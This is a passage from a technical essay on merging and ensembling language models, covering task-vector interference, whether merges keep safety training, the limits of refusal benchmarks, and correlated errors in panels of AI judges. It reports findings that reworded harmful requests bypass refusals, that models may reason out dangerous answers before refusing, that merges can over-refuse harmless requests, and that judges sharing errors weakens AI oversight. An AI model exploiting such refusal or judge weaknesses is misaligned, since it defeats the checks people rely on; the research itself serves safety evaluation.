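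One is dilution. An average of eight models contains only an eighth of each task vector, and a model with an eighth of the WNLI vector and nothing else might do badly on WNLI too. (This is the shrinkage term of the interference functional.) The other is that a large task vector can swamp a small one. Suppose that the loss on A's task is

(1 − x₁)² + 0.01x₂²,

with A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 10). The base model has a loss of 1, A alone has 0, B alone has 2, and the two together have 1. B has wiped out everything A gained, yet the epistasis is 1 − 0 − 2 + 1 = 0. Applying only a tenth of B brings the loss down to 0.01.

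Scale clearly causes part of the problem. When Chaichana and colleagues merged LoRA fine-tunes of Llama 3.1-8B for five tasks, tuning the coefficient raised task arithmetic's score from 45.9% to 66.4%. The Mistral fine-tunes that merged worst had changes averaging 1.15 in size, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 for the rest, although size had almost no predictive value for the factual corrections. Zhou and colleagues' results also suggest that scale matters. Their formula gave gradient distance, which depends on both the size and direction of the gradients, about twelve times the weight of gradient cosine similarity, which depends only on direction.

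Tuning the scale doesn't repair everything, though. The Llama specialists averaged 90.5%, while Chaichana and colleagues' best merge, which used their own method, reached 74.3%. Dilution can't easily explain the WNLI result either. Shrinking the WNLI task vector should move the model back towards the base model, which is unlikely to get 62 of 71 questions wrong, so the other seven vectors must have contributed something. Their effect needn't be epistasis. If the RTE vector alone makes the base model answer WNLI backwards, the damage is a side effect of that vector and would occur with or without the WNLI vector.

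An experiment could settle the question for pairs. For plain averages of two of the eight Qwen2.5-3B fine-tunes, it would need the base model, eight models that each add half of one task vector to the base, and the 28 averages. Each average would be tested on both of its tasks, as would the base model and the pair's two half-strength models. Cao and colleagues have already made the 28 averages, so only the base model and the eight half-strength models, which take little compute to make, are missing. The experimenters should record loss as well as accuracy, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and that ceiling can make two changes appear to interact when their effects on the loss simply add.

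## Whether a safe model and a capable model can be merged into one that is both

A developer who wants a safe medical model will often find two descendants of the same base model: a chat model trained to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that has more medical knowledge but has lost that training or never had it. Merging the two takes minutes, but *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) describes the loss of safety from such merges as documented, and Song and Zheng call the trade-off between capability and safety difficult to navigate.

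Non-convex synergy suggests that the difficulty might be unavoidable. The argument has four premises.

1. Safety and capability depend on weights that work together.
2. The weight changes that produce one of them spoil the other.
3. Every mixture of a safe model and a capable model therefore loses too much of one or the other.
4. No better choice of coefficients, layers or data, and no brief retraining, avoids this loss.

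The last two premises are about every possible mixture, so a single mixture that keeps enough safety and capability refutes them for that pair of models. They are hard to prove because even a hundred bad mixtures show little about the next one. How much loss is "too much" depends on the use, so a developer has to set minimums for safety and capability and then ask whether any mixture meets both.

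Nearly all the experiments measure safety by whether a model refuses harmful requests. A second language model judges whether each answer gives dangerous help.

### The safety tax

Safety and capability can conflict even without merging. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on harmless conversations between doctors and patients. The share of harmful requests that the model helped with rose from 1.2% to 38.9%. Fine-tuning the original model to write code instead raised the share to 11.7%.

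Safety training can also make a model less capable. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and training them to do this often weakens their refusals. Developers therefore add safety training afterwards, which tends to make the models worse at reasoning. Huang and colleagues named this loss the "safety tax" in 2025.

Some of the lost safety comes from the use of written reasoning rather than from changed weights. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without written reasoning. Turning the reasoning on raised the share of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8% in the model with 1.7 billion weights. In the model with 8 billion, the share went from 18.3% to 20.0%, a difference that could be chance. Both modes use the same weights, so a merge that perfectly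 preserved the weights responsible for safety would not prevent this effect.

### How many weights safety needs

If safety depended on a delicate arrangement of weights throughout the network, adding it to a finished reasoning model should take many changes. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that it takes very few. They trained three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, on harmful requests paired with refusals. They did this once with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and once with LoRA, which replaces each chosen weight matrix W with

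W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

Here B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a constant. With r = 1, a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix gets 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million.

Full fine-tuning and LoRA made the models about equally safe, but full fine-tuning made them worse at reasoning. The LoRA models performed close to the originals in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. The smallest model improved, while the largest got slightly worse at mathematics and programming. A LoRA rank of 1 worked about as well as any higher rank. In the largest model, correcting one matrix per layer in 16 of the 48 layers was enough, though programming performance fell slightly more.

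This is good evidence that safety training doesn't have to disturb reasoning. It is weaker evidence about merging, because the LoRA correction was trained on top of the reasoning weights and could adapt to them, while the safety vector in a merge comes from a different model. The experiment shows that safe and capable models exist very close to the reasoning model, but it doesn't show that merging two finished models will produce one.

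Xue and Mirzasoleiman also offer a theory of when LoRA works, based on a simple linear model. Let Δ be the amount by which r exceeds what the new task needs, and let d be the intrinsic dimension of the old capability, which is roughly the number of directions it uses. If r is large enough for the new task, the damage to the old capability is at most about

C · Δ/d,

where C is the loss of a model that has forgotten the capability entirely. If r is too high by 3, the damage is at most 2.5% of C for d = 118.5 and 19% for d = 15.5. A complex capability such as reasoning should therefore survive LoRA better than a simple one.

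But the theory assumes that the two tasks rely on perpendicular sets of input directions, which comes close to assuming that they don't interfere. It explains how full fine-tuning can needlessly damage a separate capability, but it can't show that safety and reasoning are separate.

Two of their other results leave open the possibility that safety and capability partly overlap in the weights. When they removed from the correction the directions that the reasoning model's own weights use most, the model became less safe, and they had to enlarge the rest of the correction to compensate. LoRA also failed to give a good trade-off on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model without special training in reasoning. They suggest that following instructions has a lower intrinsic dimension than reasoning. But this model is less than a quarter the size of the smallest reasoning model they tested, so its size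 could be the cause.

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning and safety rely on the same parts of a model. In two chat models with about 7 billion weights, the researchers disabled the tenth of attention heads in the first 11 layers that best distinguished true from false answers to reasoning questions. This reduced the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the later layers to distinguish true from false answers from a little over 60% to chance. A similar classifier still distinguished safe from unsafe answers almost perfectly.

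This appears to count against the premise that safety and capability depend on weights that work together, but Hu, Datla and colleagues argue that the models are easy to fool because they refuse based on surface cues, without working out why a request is harmful. When they trained Llama-2-7B on refusals that included step-by-step reasons, harmful requests, most of them disguised, succeeded 7.6% of the time on average, compared with 26.0% after ordinary refusal training.

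Making a model refuse harmful requests may take only a small correction in a few layers, but refusals that hold up against disguised requests may rely on the same weights that make the model good at reasoning. If so, the refusals that are easiest to merge into a capable model would also be the easiest to bypass.

### Refusing harm and recognising it

Choudhary and colleagues provide the clearest case of a merge preserving one behaviour while weakening another. They merged two fine-tunes of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google chat model. One had learned to refuse harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of 262,000 examples. The other had learned to grade the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 3, using a medical data set called CARES. All figures in the table are percentages.

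| Model | Harm graded correctly | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading fine-tune | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal fine-tune | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Spherical interpolation | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

Every merged model kept most of the refusals and lost nearly all of the grading ability. The two task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.011, so the fine-tunes had not moved the weights in opposite directions. But the refusal vector was four to five times longer than the grading vector in every layer. TIES favours large changes, and it kept the refusal vector's sign in 73.5% of the sign conflicts.

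The refusal model had also been trained on about 29 times as much data as the grading model. Choudhary and colleagues retrained it on 9,000 examples, to match the grading model, and repeated the merges. The plain average now refused only 58.8% of harmful requests and still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly. With DARE and TIES the outcome reversed, with grading accuracy rising to 20.0% and refusals falling to 29.2%. The size of the vectors thus affects which behaviour dominates, but using equal amounts of data didn't preserve both. Rescaling the two vectors to the same length would test this more directly, but Choudhary and colleagues leave that to future work.

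The experiment doesn't establish that the refusal vector made the grading worse. Every merge gave each of the two models a coefficient of ½, so halving the grading vector could explain the loss by itself. Choudhary and colleagues did not test the base model with only half of the grading vector added.

The low scores may also reflect answer format. Guessing among four grades would be right about 25% of the time, so the base model's 0.3% suggests it usually didn't give a grade in the required form. A merged model that recognises a dangerous prompt and refuses it also gets no credit for grading. The two fine-tunes had in effect learned different replies to the same kind of prompt, which would explain why the grading model refused even fewer harmful requests than the base model. A medical model and a safe chat model conflict less directly, because most medical questions don't call for a refusal.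 The results also come from only one pair of fine-tunes of one model with a billion weights.

### What mixtures of safe and capable models keep

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) ran what they believe was the first safety evaluation of merged language models. They used TIES and other methods to merge chat models with models specialized in biology or in science and mathematics, and kept the merged models that were most accurate in the specialized field.

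Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, took a base model and two models made from it, a chat model and a specialist. Their method, MergeAlign, adds the task vectors of the chat model and the specialist to the base model at full strength. Farn and colleagues instead averaged each fine-tuned model with the chat model it started from, so their base model was also the safe model in the merge.

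The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered safely, and its score in the specialist's field.

| Merge | Safety: safe parent | Safety: capable parent | Safety: merged | Skill: safe parent | Skill: capable parent | Skill: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammoud and colleagues, biology | 97.9 | 48.3 | 89.3 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 74.1 |
| Hammoud and colleagues, science | 91.5 | 64.8 | 72.7 | 49.6 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
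| Thakkar and colleagues, medicine | 99.3 | 67.8 | 99.7 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 61.3 |
| Thakkar and colleagues, finance | 99.3 | 79.7 | 99.7 | 70.8 | 74.5 | 74.1 |
| Farn and colleagues, medical advice | 98.8 | 61.2 | 95.9 | 52 | 57 | 57 |

Hammoud and colleagues' mixtures scored higher on knowledge than either parent but 9 and 19 points lower on safety than the chat models, a loss that a developer could reasonably call too much. MergeAlign kept all of the chat model's safety on this test and nearly all of the specialist's skill, so on these measures it contradicts the premise that every mixture loses too much. Each parent had what the other lacked, and MergeAlign added both sets of changes at full strength. Coefficients below 1 gave worse results.

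MergeAlign also did better than training the medical specialist directly on human preferences about safety. With full fine-tuning, the preference-trained model was safe on 89.6% of requests and lost 2.8 points of medical skill. The comparison is a little unfair because the preference training used only 7,000 examples, while MergeAlign used the results of Meta's much larger effort.

The success is less impressive than it looks, because the chat model was already within four points of the specialist in both fields and there was little skill to lose. The averages also hide some losses. In finance, the merged model scored 8.8 points higher than the specialist at judging the sentiment of financial phrases, but 6.8 points lower on conversational questions about financial data.

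Farn and colleagues' results show why a blend can work. The merged medical model helped with only 4% of harmful requests, whereas a model halfway between its parents would have helped with about 20% if harmful answers increased in a straight line from one parent to the other. The merged model also kept the whole gain on the medical task, though that score only measures how similar its replies are to reference answers, which is a crude measure of medical skill. For Llama-3.1-8B, on another set of requests, the blend gave harmful answers 0.3% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the chat model and 4.2% for the fine-tuned model. But the choice of method mattered a great deal, since spherical interpolation and DARE left the medical model helping with 24% and 23% of harmful requests.

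Mathematical skill is harder to preserve. When Thakkar and colleagues applied MergeAlign to specialists from the Qwen2.5 family, the programming model became safer and kept most of its skill, but the mathematics model lost both safety and skill. Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) report something similar in *ReasonAny*, where they merged a safety-trained Qwen2.5 model with a reasoning model of the same size, about 7 billion weights. ReasonAny is also the name of their own merging method.

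| Model | Average of nine capability tests | AIME (competition mathematics) | HarmBench (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe parent | 50.9 | 13.3 | 0.08 |
| Reasoning parent | 64.9 | 60.0 | 0.46 |
| Linear blend | 37.8 | 0.0 | 0.31 |
| DARE | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| ReasonAny | 59.3 | 33.3 | 0.08 |

The linear blend supports the argument best. It was less capable on average than either parent, and on two of the three safety tests it was also less safe than either.

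However, this doesn't look like a trade between safety and capability, because the merge weakened a skill that both parents had. The parents solved 69% and 87% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and the blend solved 50%. An ordinary loss barrier would have this effect whatever the two models had learned. Xue and Mirzasoleiman note that learning to reason usually takes larger weight changes than learning to follow instructions, and models that have moved further are more likely to have a barrier between them.

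### Can a mixture be less safe than both parents?

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged chat models with the base models they were trained from. Training a base model to chat makes it overconfident, and merging the two partly corrects this. Many of the merged models were also more accurate than either original model.

The table gives results for Gemma-3-12B. ToxiGen tests for toxicity, and WMDP tests for knowledge that could help someone build weapons.

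| Share of chat model | ToxiGen (higher is safer) | WMDP (lower is safer) | Hard mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 16.3 | 19.4 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 43.0 | 47.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 55.1 | 76.2 |
| 1 (chat model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 55.8 | 77.1 |

Mixing in a tenth of the base model removed about two thirds of the chat model's advantage on ToxiGen and almost none of its mathematical skill. In Farn and colleagues' blends, by contrast, safety held up well to the midpoint. There is no general rule about which of the two fades first. (ToxiGen may be a blunt instrument here. The base model and the first three blends all scored exactly 43.2, as they would if each gave the same answer to every question.)

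Hu, Minixhofer and Collier argue that such merges pose little risk to the public because anyone can already download the base model. They write that any merge of the two is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone."

This assumes that there is no valley in safety on the line between the two models. If f(λ) is the safety of a blend with a share λ of the chat model, the claim requires

f(λ) ≥ f(0) for every λ between 0 and 1.

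The chat model is safer than the base model, so f(1) > f(0), but we can't infer from this how safe the merged models in between are.

Their own figures include cases where the blends do slightly worse than both parents. The base version of Qwen-2.5-7B scores 60.3 on ToxiGen, and all nine blends score lower, between 57.8 and 59.3. On WMDP, all nine Gemma blends show more knowledge of weapons than either parent. The differences are at most 2.6 points. Neighbouring blends are also nearly the same model, so these results are weaker evidence than nine separate tests would be.

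Hammoud and colleagues' experiments include a much deeper valley. They merged three models that were safe on 91.6%, 80.0% and 65.0% of harmful requests. When they chose the coefficients using only questions from the specialists' fields, the merged model was safe on 49.1%, well below its least safe parent. (They used TIES for this merge, so the result isn't a point on a straight line or a plain average of the three.)

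Another problem with treating the base model as a floor is that a blend could be much better at harmful tasks, even if it were no more likely to attempt them. The Gemma blend with a 0.9 share of the chat model solves more than three times as many hard mathematics problems as the base model and follows instructions about four times as often.

### Choosing what to mix

The fourth premise rules out every remedy, and researchers have tried several.

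Hammoud and colleagues changed how they chose the coefficients. They generated 1,000 harmful questions with refusals, and 1,000 questions from the specialists' fields with answers. A search by simulated evolution then looked for the merge with the lowest value of

L_safety + 0.3 · L_expert,

the losses on the two sets. Without the safety questions, the search had produced a biology model that was safe on 79.8% of harmful requests and scored 73.2 in biology. With them, it found one that was safe on 96.0% and scored 73.6. The better mixture had been available all along, but the earlier search had no reason to prefer it.

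This remedy worked less well for the science model, which was safe on 78.1% of requests, far below its safe parent's 91.5%. When the biology search ran twice as long, a trade-off reappeared, with safety rising to 97.3% and the biology score falling to 72.2. Llama Guard 2 was used both to pick out refusals for the search and to judge the final models, so the search may have partly tuned the models to Llama Guard 2's judgments.

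Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, chose which layers to mix. They made two LoRA fine-tunes of a chat model, one for a task and one for refusing harmful requests. For each layer, they took the chat model's task vector, V, to represent what safety training had done. They projected the task fine-tune's change, ΔW, onto V by computing

CΔW, where C = VVᵀ/‖V‖,

and measured the cosine between ΔW and CΔW. A low cosine means that the fine-tune moved the layer away from the directions of safety training. They blended only the layers whose cosine fell below a threshold, usually around 0.7, and left the rest of the task fine-tune alone.

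The experiments covered four chat models, each fine-tuned once for grade-school mathematics and once for questions about medical research. In six of the eight cases, the merged model was more accurate than the fine-tuned model and gave fewer harmful answers than the original chat model on both safety tests. With Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, accuracy in mathematics was 54.6% for the chat model, 77.0% for the fine-tuned model and 78.4% for the merged model. Their rates of harmful answers on one safety test were 14.2%, 22.1% and 10.1%, respectively. In the two exceptions, both using Llama-2, the merged models lost about 0.4 points of accuracy and remained less safe than the original chat model.

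The method depended on the direction of each layer's change. When Djuhera and colleagues instead chose layers by how far their weights had moved, Llama-3.1's accuracy in mathematics fell from 78.2% to 42.1%, and harmful answers were about twice as common as with the cosine rule. They appear to have picked the threshold using the same benchmarks they report, so the margins are probably somewhat inflated. But the improvement occurred in several models and tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every mixture loses too much.

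Other methods choose individual weights. *LED-Merging* (2025) selects them by how strongly they affect each task. When it merged a safe version of Llama-3-8B with a programming model, attacks on the result succeeded 14.75% of the time, compared with 61.25% for the programming model alone. But when it merged the safe version with a mathematics model, accuracy on grade-school problems fell by about a third, from 79.0% to 52.4%. With plain task arithmetic, accuracy fell to 13.1%.

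Such methods usually keep the weights for which the loss has the steepest slopes, on the assumption that these matter most. Yang and colleagues suspected that this misses the weights responsible for reasoning. When they added only the 10% of a reasoning model's changes with the shallowest slopes to its base model, it scored 83% on grade-school mathematics. Adding the changes with the steepest slopes ruined the model. ReasonAny therefore takes the changes with shallow slopes from the reasoning model and those with steep slopes from the safe model, and drops any weight selected from both.

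The merged model was about as safe as its safe parent on all three tests and kept most of the reasoning model's general ability, but it lost much of that model's skill at the hardest problems. It scored 33.3 in competition mathematics, compared with the reasoning model's 60.0, and 69.4 on a larger and somewhat easier set of problems, compared with 86.2. A developer who wanted the reasoning model for its mathematics would probably consider this too large a loss.

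A little retraining does better. Latif and colleagues started from VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, and used 30 training prompts, half harmful and half harmless. At each step, their program made 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scored the answers of each, and moved the weights towards the copies that did best. It also pulled the weights back towards their starting point:

θ_new = θ + α·g − αλ(θ − θ_start),

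where g is the direction of improvement, α the size of the step and λ the strength of the pull. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, slightly below the 10.5% of the chat model from which VibeThinker's makers had started. The model solved 185 of 200 mathematics problems, one fewer than before. Without the pull, unsafe responses fell only to 13.8%, and the model solved two fewer problems. So staying close to the original model helped with safety too.

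The word "brief" needs some qualification, because the program generated 90,000 answers during training. Latif and colleagues trained only one model with one random seed, used the same judge for training and testing, and had checked earlier versions of the method on the test questions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's results make the general finding more believable, because their different method kept reasoning largely intact in three larger models.

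The loss can therefore be avoided for modest skills, such as grade-school mathematics or medical questions, if safety is measured by refusals. For strong reasoning models, none of these merges kept both the full reasoning ability of one parent and the full safety of the other. The methods that came closest trained the reasoning model further instead of merging it with another.

### How far refusal tests stand in for safety

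Refusal tests are better at showing that a merged model has lost safety than that it has kept it. A model that explains how to poison someone when asked directly has clearly failed, but the lack of an explanation doesn't prove that a model is safe.

A merged model with a perfect safety score may be broken. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the DARE merge had a perfect score of 0.00 on HarmBench but solved only 0.5% of grade-school mathematics problems. It gave no dangerous help because it could hardly help with anything. Missing answers can also make a model look safer than it is, though the effect is milder. In one of Latif and colleagues' tests, VibeThinker-3B finished an answer to only 63.8% of the prompts, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as refusals would have lowered the unsafe rate to 11.7%.

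The merged model may also refuse too many harmless requests. If it were tested only on harmful requests, a model that refused more of everything would look like a success. Choudhary and colleagues' merged models refused between 19% and 27% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the base model. Latif and colleagues rewarded helpful answers to harmless prompts during training, but acknowledge that they still need a separate test for excessive refusals.

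Whether a model refuses can also depend on how the request is worded. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of harmful requests in their original form, and with 91.5% when Latif and colleagues used the most effective of 20 ways of rewording them. The second figure is a worst case, but attackers look for those. Xue and Mirzasoleiman deliberately left such attacks out of their tests, so they can't rule out that their LoRA models learned only the shallow refusals that Hu, Datla and colleagues describe.

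A reasoning model can also work out a dangerous answer in its visible reasoning and then politely refuse, which a check of final answers alone would miss. Latif and colleagues found that turning reasoning on in the Qwen3 models raised the unsafe rate by 2 to 9 points when they counted only unsafe answers, and by 5 to 13 points when they also counted unsafe reasoning.

Finally, the merging experiments tested only part of safety. They measured harmful answers, toxicity, the grading of harm and knowledge about weapons, but not whether a merged model deceives its users or what it does when it can run programs and spend money without supervision. Safe behaviour in those situations may depend on much more of the network than refusal does, so a rank-1 correction that teaches a model to refuse is poor evidence that merging would preserve it.

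## Ensembles, which combine outputs instead of weights

An ensemble runs each network separately and combines their outputs, so a loss barrier on the straight line between their weights doesn't affect it. Two networks with their hidden units in different orders can therefore form a good ensemble, even though averaging their weights would produce a useless network. Ensembles can still fail, because some outputs can't sensibly be averaged and the members often make the same mistakes.

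### A guarantee for the loss but not for accuracy

Suppose that M models give the right answer probabilities p₁ to p_M, and that the ensemble uses their mean, p̄. Log loss, the usual loss for language models, is −ln p. This is a convex function of p, so its graph never falls below any of its tangents. The tangent at p̄ gives

−ln pᵢ ≥ −ln p̄ − (pᵢ − p̄)/p̄

for every model. When we average this over the models, the last term vanishes, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. That leaves

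(−ln p₁ − ln p₂ − … − ln p_M)/M ≥ −ln p̄.

The ensemble's loss is therefore at most the average loss of its members, on every input and so on every test set. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, and the same argument works for any loss that is convex in the output. (Many ensembles average the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities, called logits. Log loss is convex in those too.)

The guarantee compares the ensemble's loss with the average loss of its members, not the loss of its best member. If one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their losses are 0.105 and 2.303, which average 1.204. The ensemble gives it a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.693. That is well below the average, but anyone who knew which model was better could get a much lower loss by using it alone.

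Accuracy has no such guarantee, because an answer counts as right or wrong depending on whether its probability crosses a threshold. Suppose three models answer three yes-or-no questions. On each question, two models give the right answer a probability of 0.51 and the third gives it 0.1, with a different model giving 0.1 each time. Every model gets two of the three questions right. The ensemble gives the right answer a probability of (0.51 + 0.51 + 0.1)/3 = 0.37 every time, so it gets all three wrong. Its log loss is still better than the members' average, at 0.99 compared with 1.22.

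A soup of models with similar weights approximates their ensemble, but combining the two methods can still improve accuracy. When Kiss and colleagues mixed both the weights and the outputs of matched image classifiers, they consistently got higher accuracy than by averaging outputs alone.

### Three voters who are each right 60% of the time

Let three models answer yes-or-no questions, each of them correctly 60% of the time, and take the majority vote. If their errors are independent, the vote is right with probability

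0.6³ + 3 · 0.6² · 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648,

where the first term covers three right answers and the second covers exactly two. If the models are identical, the vote is just one model's answer, and it is right 60% of the time.

The vote can also do worse than every voter. Over 100 questions, the three models give 180 right answers between them. Let c be the number of questions on which the vote is right. Each of those questions accounts for at most three right answers, and each of the others for at most one, since two would have won the vote. So

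180 ≤ 3c + (100 − c) = 100 + 2c,

and c is at least 40. The models reach this minimum if all three are right on the same 40 questions and exactly one is right on each of the other 60, with each model taking 20 of those. Each model is then right on 40 + 20 = 60 questions, but the vote is right on only 40. The best case is 90, which happens if exactly two models are right on 90 questions and none on the last 10.

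In the worst case, any two of the models are both wrong on 20% of the questions, compared with 16% if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is then only 0.17. Identical models have a correlation of 1, yet their majority vote is more accurate, so a low correlation doesn't guarantee a good vote. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) makes the same point about panels of AI judges, where errors concentrated in a small group can lower the measured correlation while making the majority less reliable.

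### When the outputs themselves don't mix

Two drivers see an obstacle in the middle of the road. One steers left, the other steers right, and each would pass it safely. The average of their steering angles would send a car straight ahead into the obstacle.

Jensen's inequality doesn't help here, because the loss isn't convex in the steering angle. Ensembles avoid epistasis between weights, but it can still occur in their outputs. This failure is reciprocal sign epistasis between two changes to an action. Driving straight on causes a crash, which has a loss of 1. Steering left or steering right has a loss of 0, but the two changes together cancel out, so the car crashes and the loss is 1 again. The epistasis is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2.

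The remedy is to choose between actions instead of averaging them. The ensemble can average the probabilities that its members give to "left" and "right", and then pick one. This works less well when the ensemble builds a long plan one step at a time. If one route goes left and then right, and another goes right and then left, choosing each step separately can produce left and then left. Language models reduce this problem by choosing each step based on the earlier ones.

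Shared mistakes are a form of correlation, not epistasis. Each member of an ensemble gives the same output it would give alone, so the result of a vote can be worked out from the members' separate answers, but a merged model's output can't be worked out from its parents' answers. The two problems can also occur independently. A network and a reordered copy of itself make exactly the same errors, so an ensemble of them performs the same as either one alone, but averaging their weights may produce a useless model.

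### Shared errors among language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When both models were wrong, they agreed 42.3% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have agreed 12.7% and 33% of the time.

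Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often, and on the Hugging Face data each shared trait added about 7 percentage points. But by the regression's estimate, unrelated models of average accuracy still agreed about 40% of the time, so a shared company or architecture explains only a small part of the agreement. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies.

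Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure they call CAPA. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

For two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, κ is about 0.42. (The full measure uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, not just their final choices.)

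Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The difficulty of the questions seemed to explain little of this trend.

They also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and after they controlled for accuracy it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging will mark that mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found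 the same effect in their data, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Many models will choose the same tempting wrong option, as people do. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and be scored as making the same error.

### Panels of AI judges

Developers often ask several models to judge an answer, hoping that their errors will cancel out. If n judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean error is

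(σ²/n) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This is the variance that a smaller panel of independent judges would have, with

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

members. However many judges a developer adds, n_eff can't exceed 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on three sets of 1,000 reasoning questions, with 100 people answering each question. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the average correlation between pairs of models was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 · 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about one time in eleven.

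These questions make the panel look worse than it might on others. Kohli deliberately included many that people disagree on and counted the majority's answer as correct, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But human annotators facing the same questions had an effective size of 5.8, so ambiguity doesn't fully explain the panel's result.

Three other studies from 2026 compared votes with single models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a vote of 15 models on legal questions. *SLMJury* (2026) reports on all ten three-member juries that five small judges can form. The table compares these votes, and Kohli's, with the best single model.

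| Task | Voters | Vote (% correct) | Best single model (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a sentence follow? (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| Does a sentence follow? (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| Which explanation fits? (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3 | 90.5 |
| Judging answers, best of ten juries | 3 | 89.61 | 89.55 |

A vote counts weak and strong models equally, so weak models that share the same mistakes can outvote a more accurate one. In the legal test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Weighting the votes doesn't help much. Kohli tested established weighting methods, and even with access to the correct answers, they closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and one whose models make independent errors.

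In the legal test, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. On four-option questions, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of the time, so the figure is weak evidence for the view in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* that the models had knowledge the vote failed to use.

The third study, *SynthAVE* (2026), is a counterexample. It used a panel of 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet it beat every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Voting also has a practical advantage not shown in the table, which is that developers can use it without the labelled questions they would need to find the best single model.

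Stronger judges share more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their three votes were worth only 1.4 independent votes. The errors of ten weaker judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of about 0.2.

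Wrong labels could account for a good part of the difference. Suppose three judges are each marked wrong on 8% of pairs, including 3% where all three are right and the label is wrong. Even if their real errors were independent, the measured correlation would be about 0.36. Hossain and colleagues checked for label noise and found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the result. But they report this for the weaker judges, whose many real errors mask the effect of wrong labels.

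On 300 pairs from a safety data set, the same three strong judges averaged 71%, but their majority vote scored 68%, a mild version of the worst case in the voting example. Adding five open judges to six frontier ones raised the majority vote's score on the safety pairs to 71.3%, the highest of any panel. On RewardBench, the same mixed panel scored 91.5%, below the 93.3% of the three strong judges alone. Adding judges whose errors are independent helps only if those judges are accurate enough.

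### Ensembles of reward models

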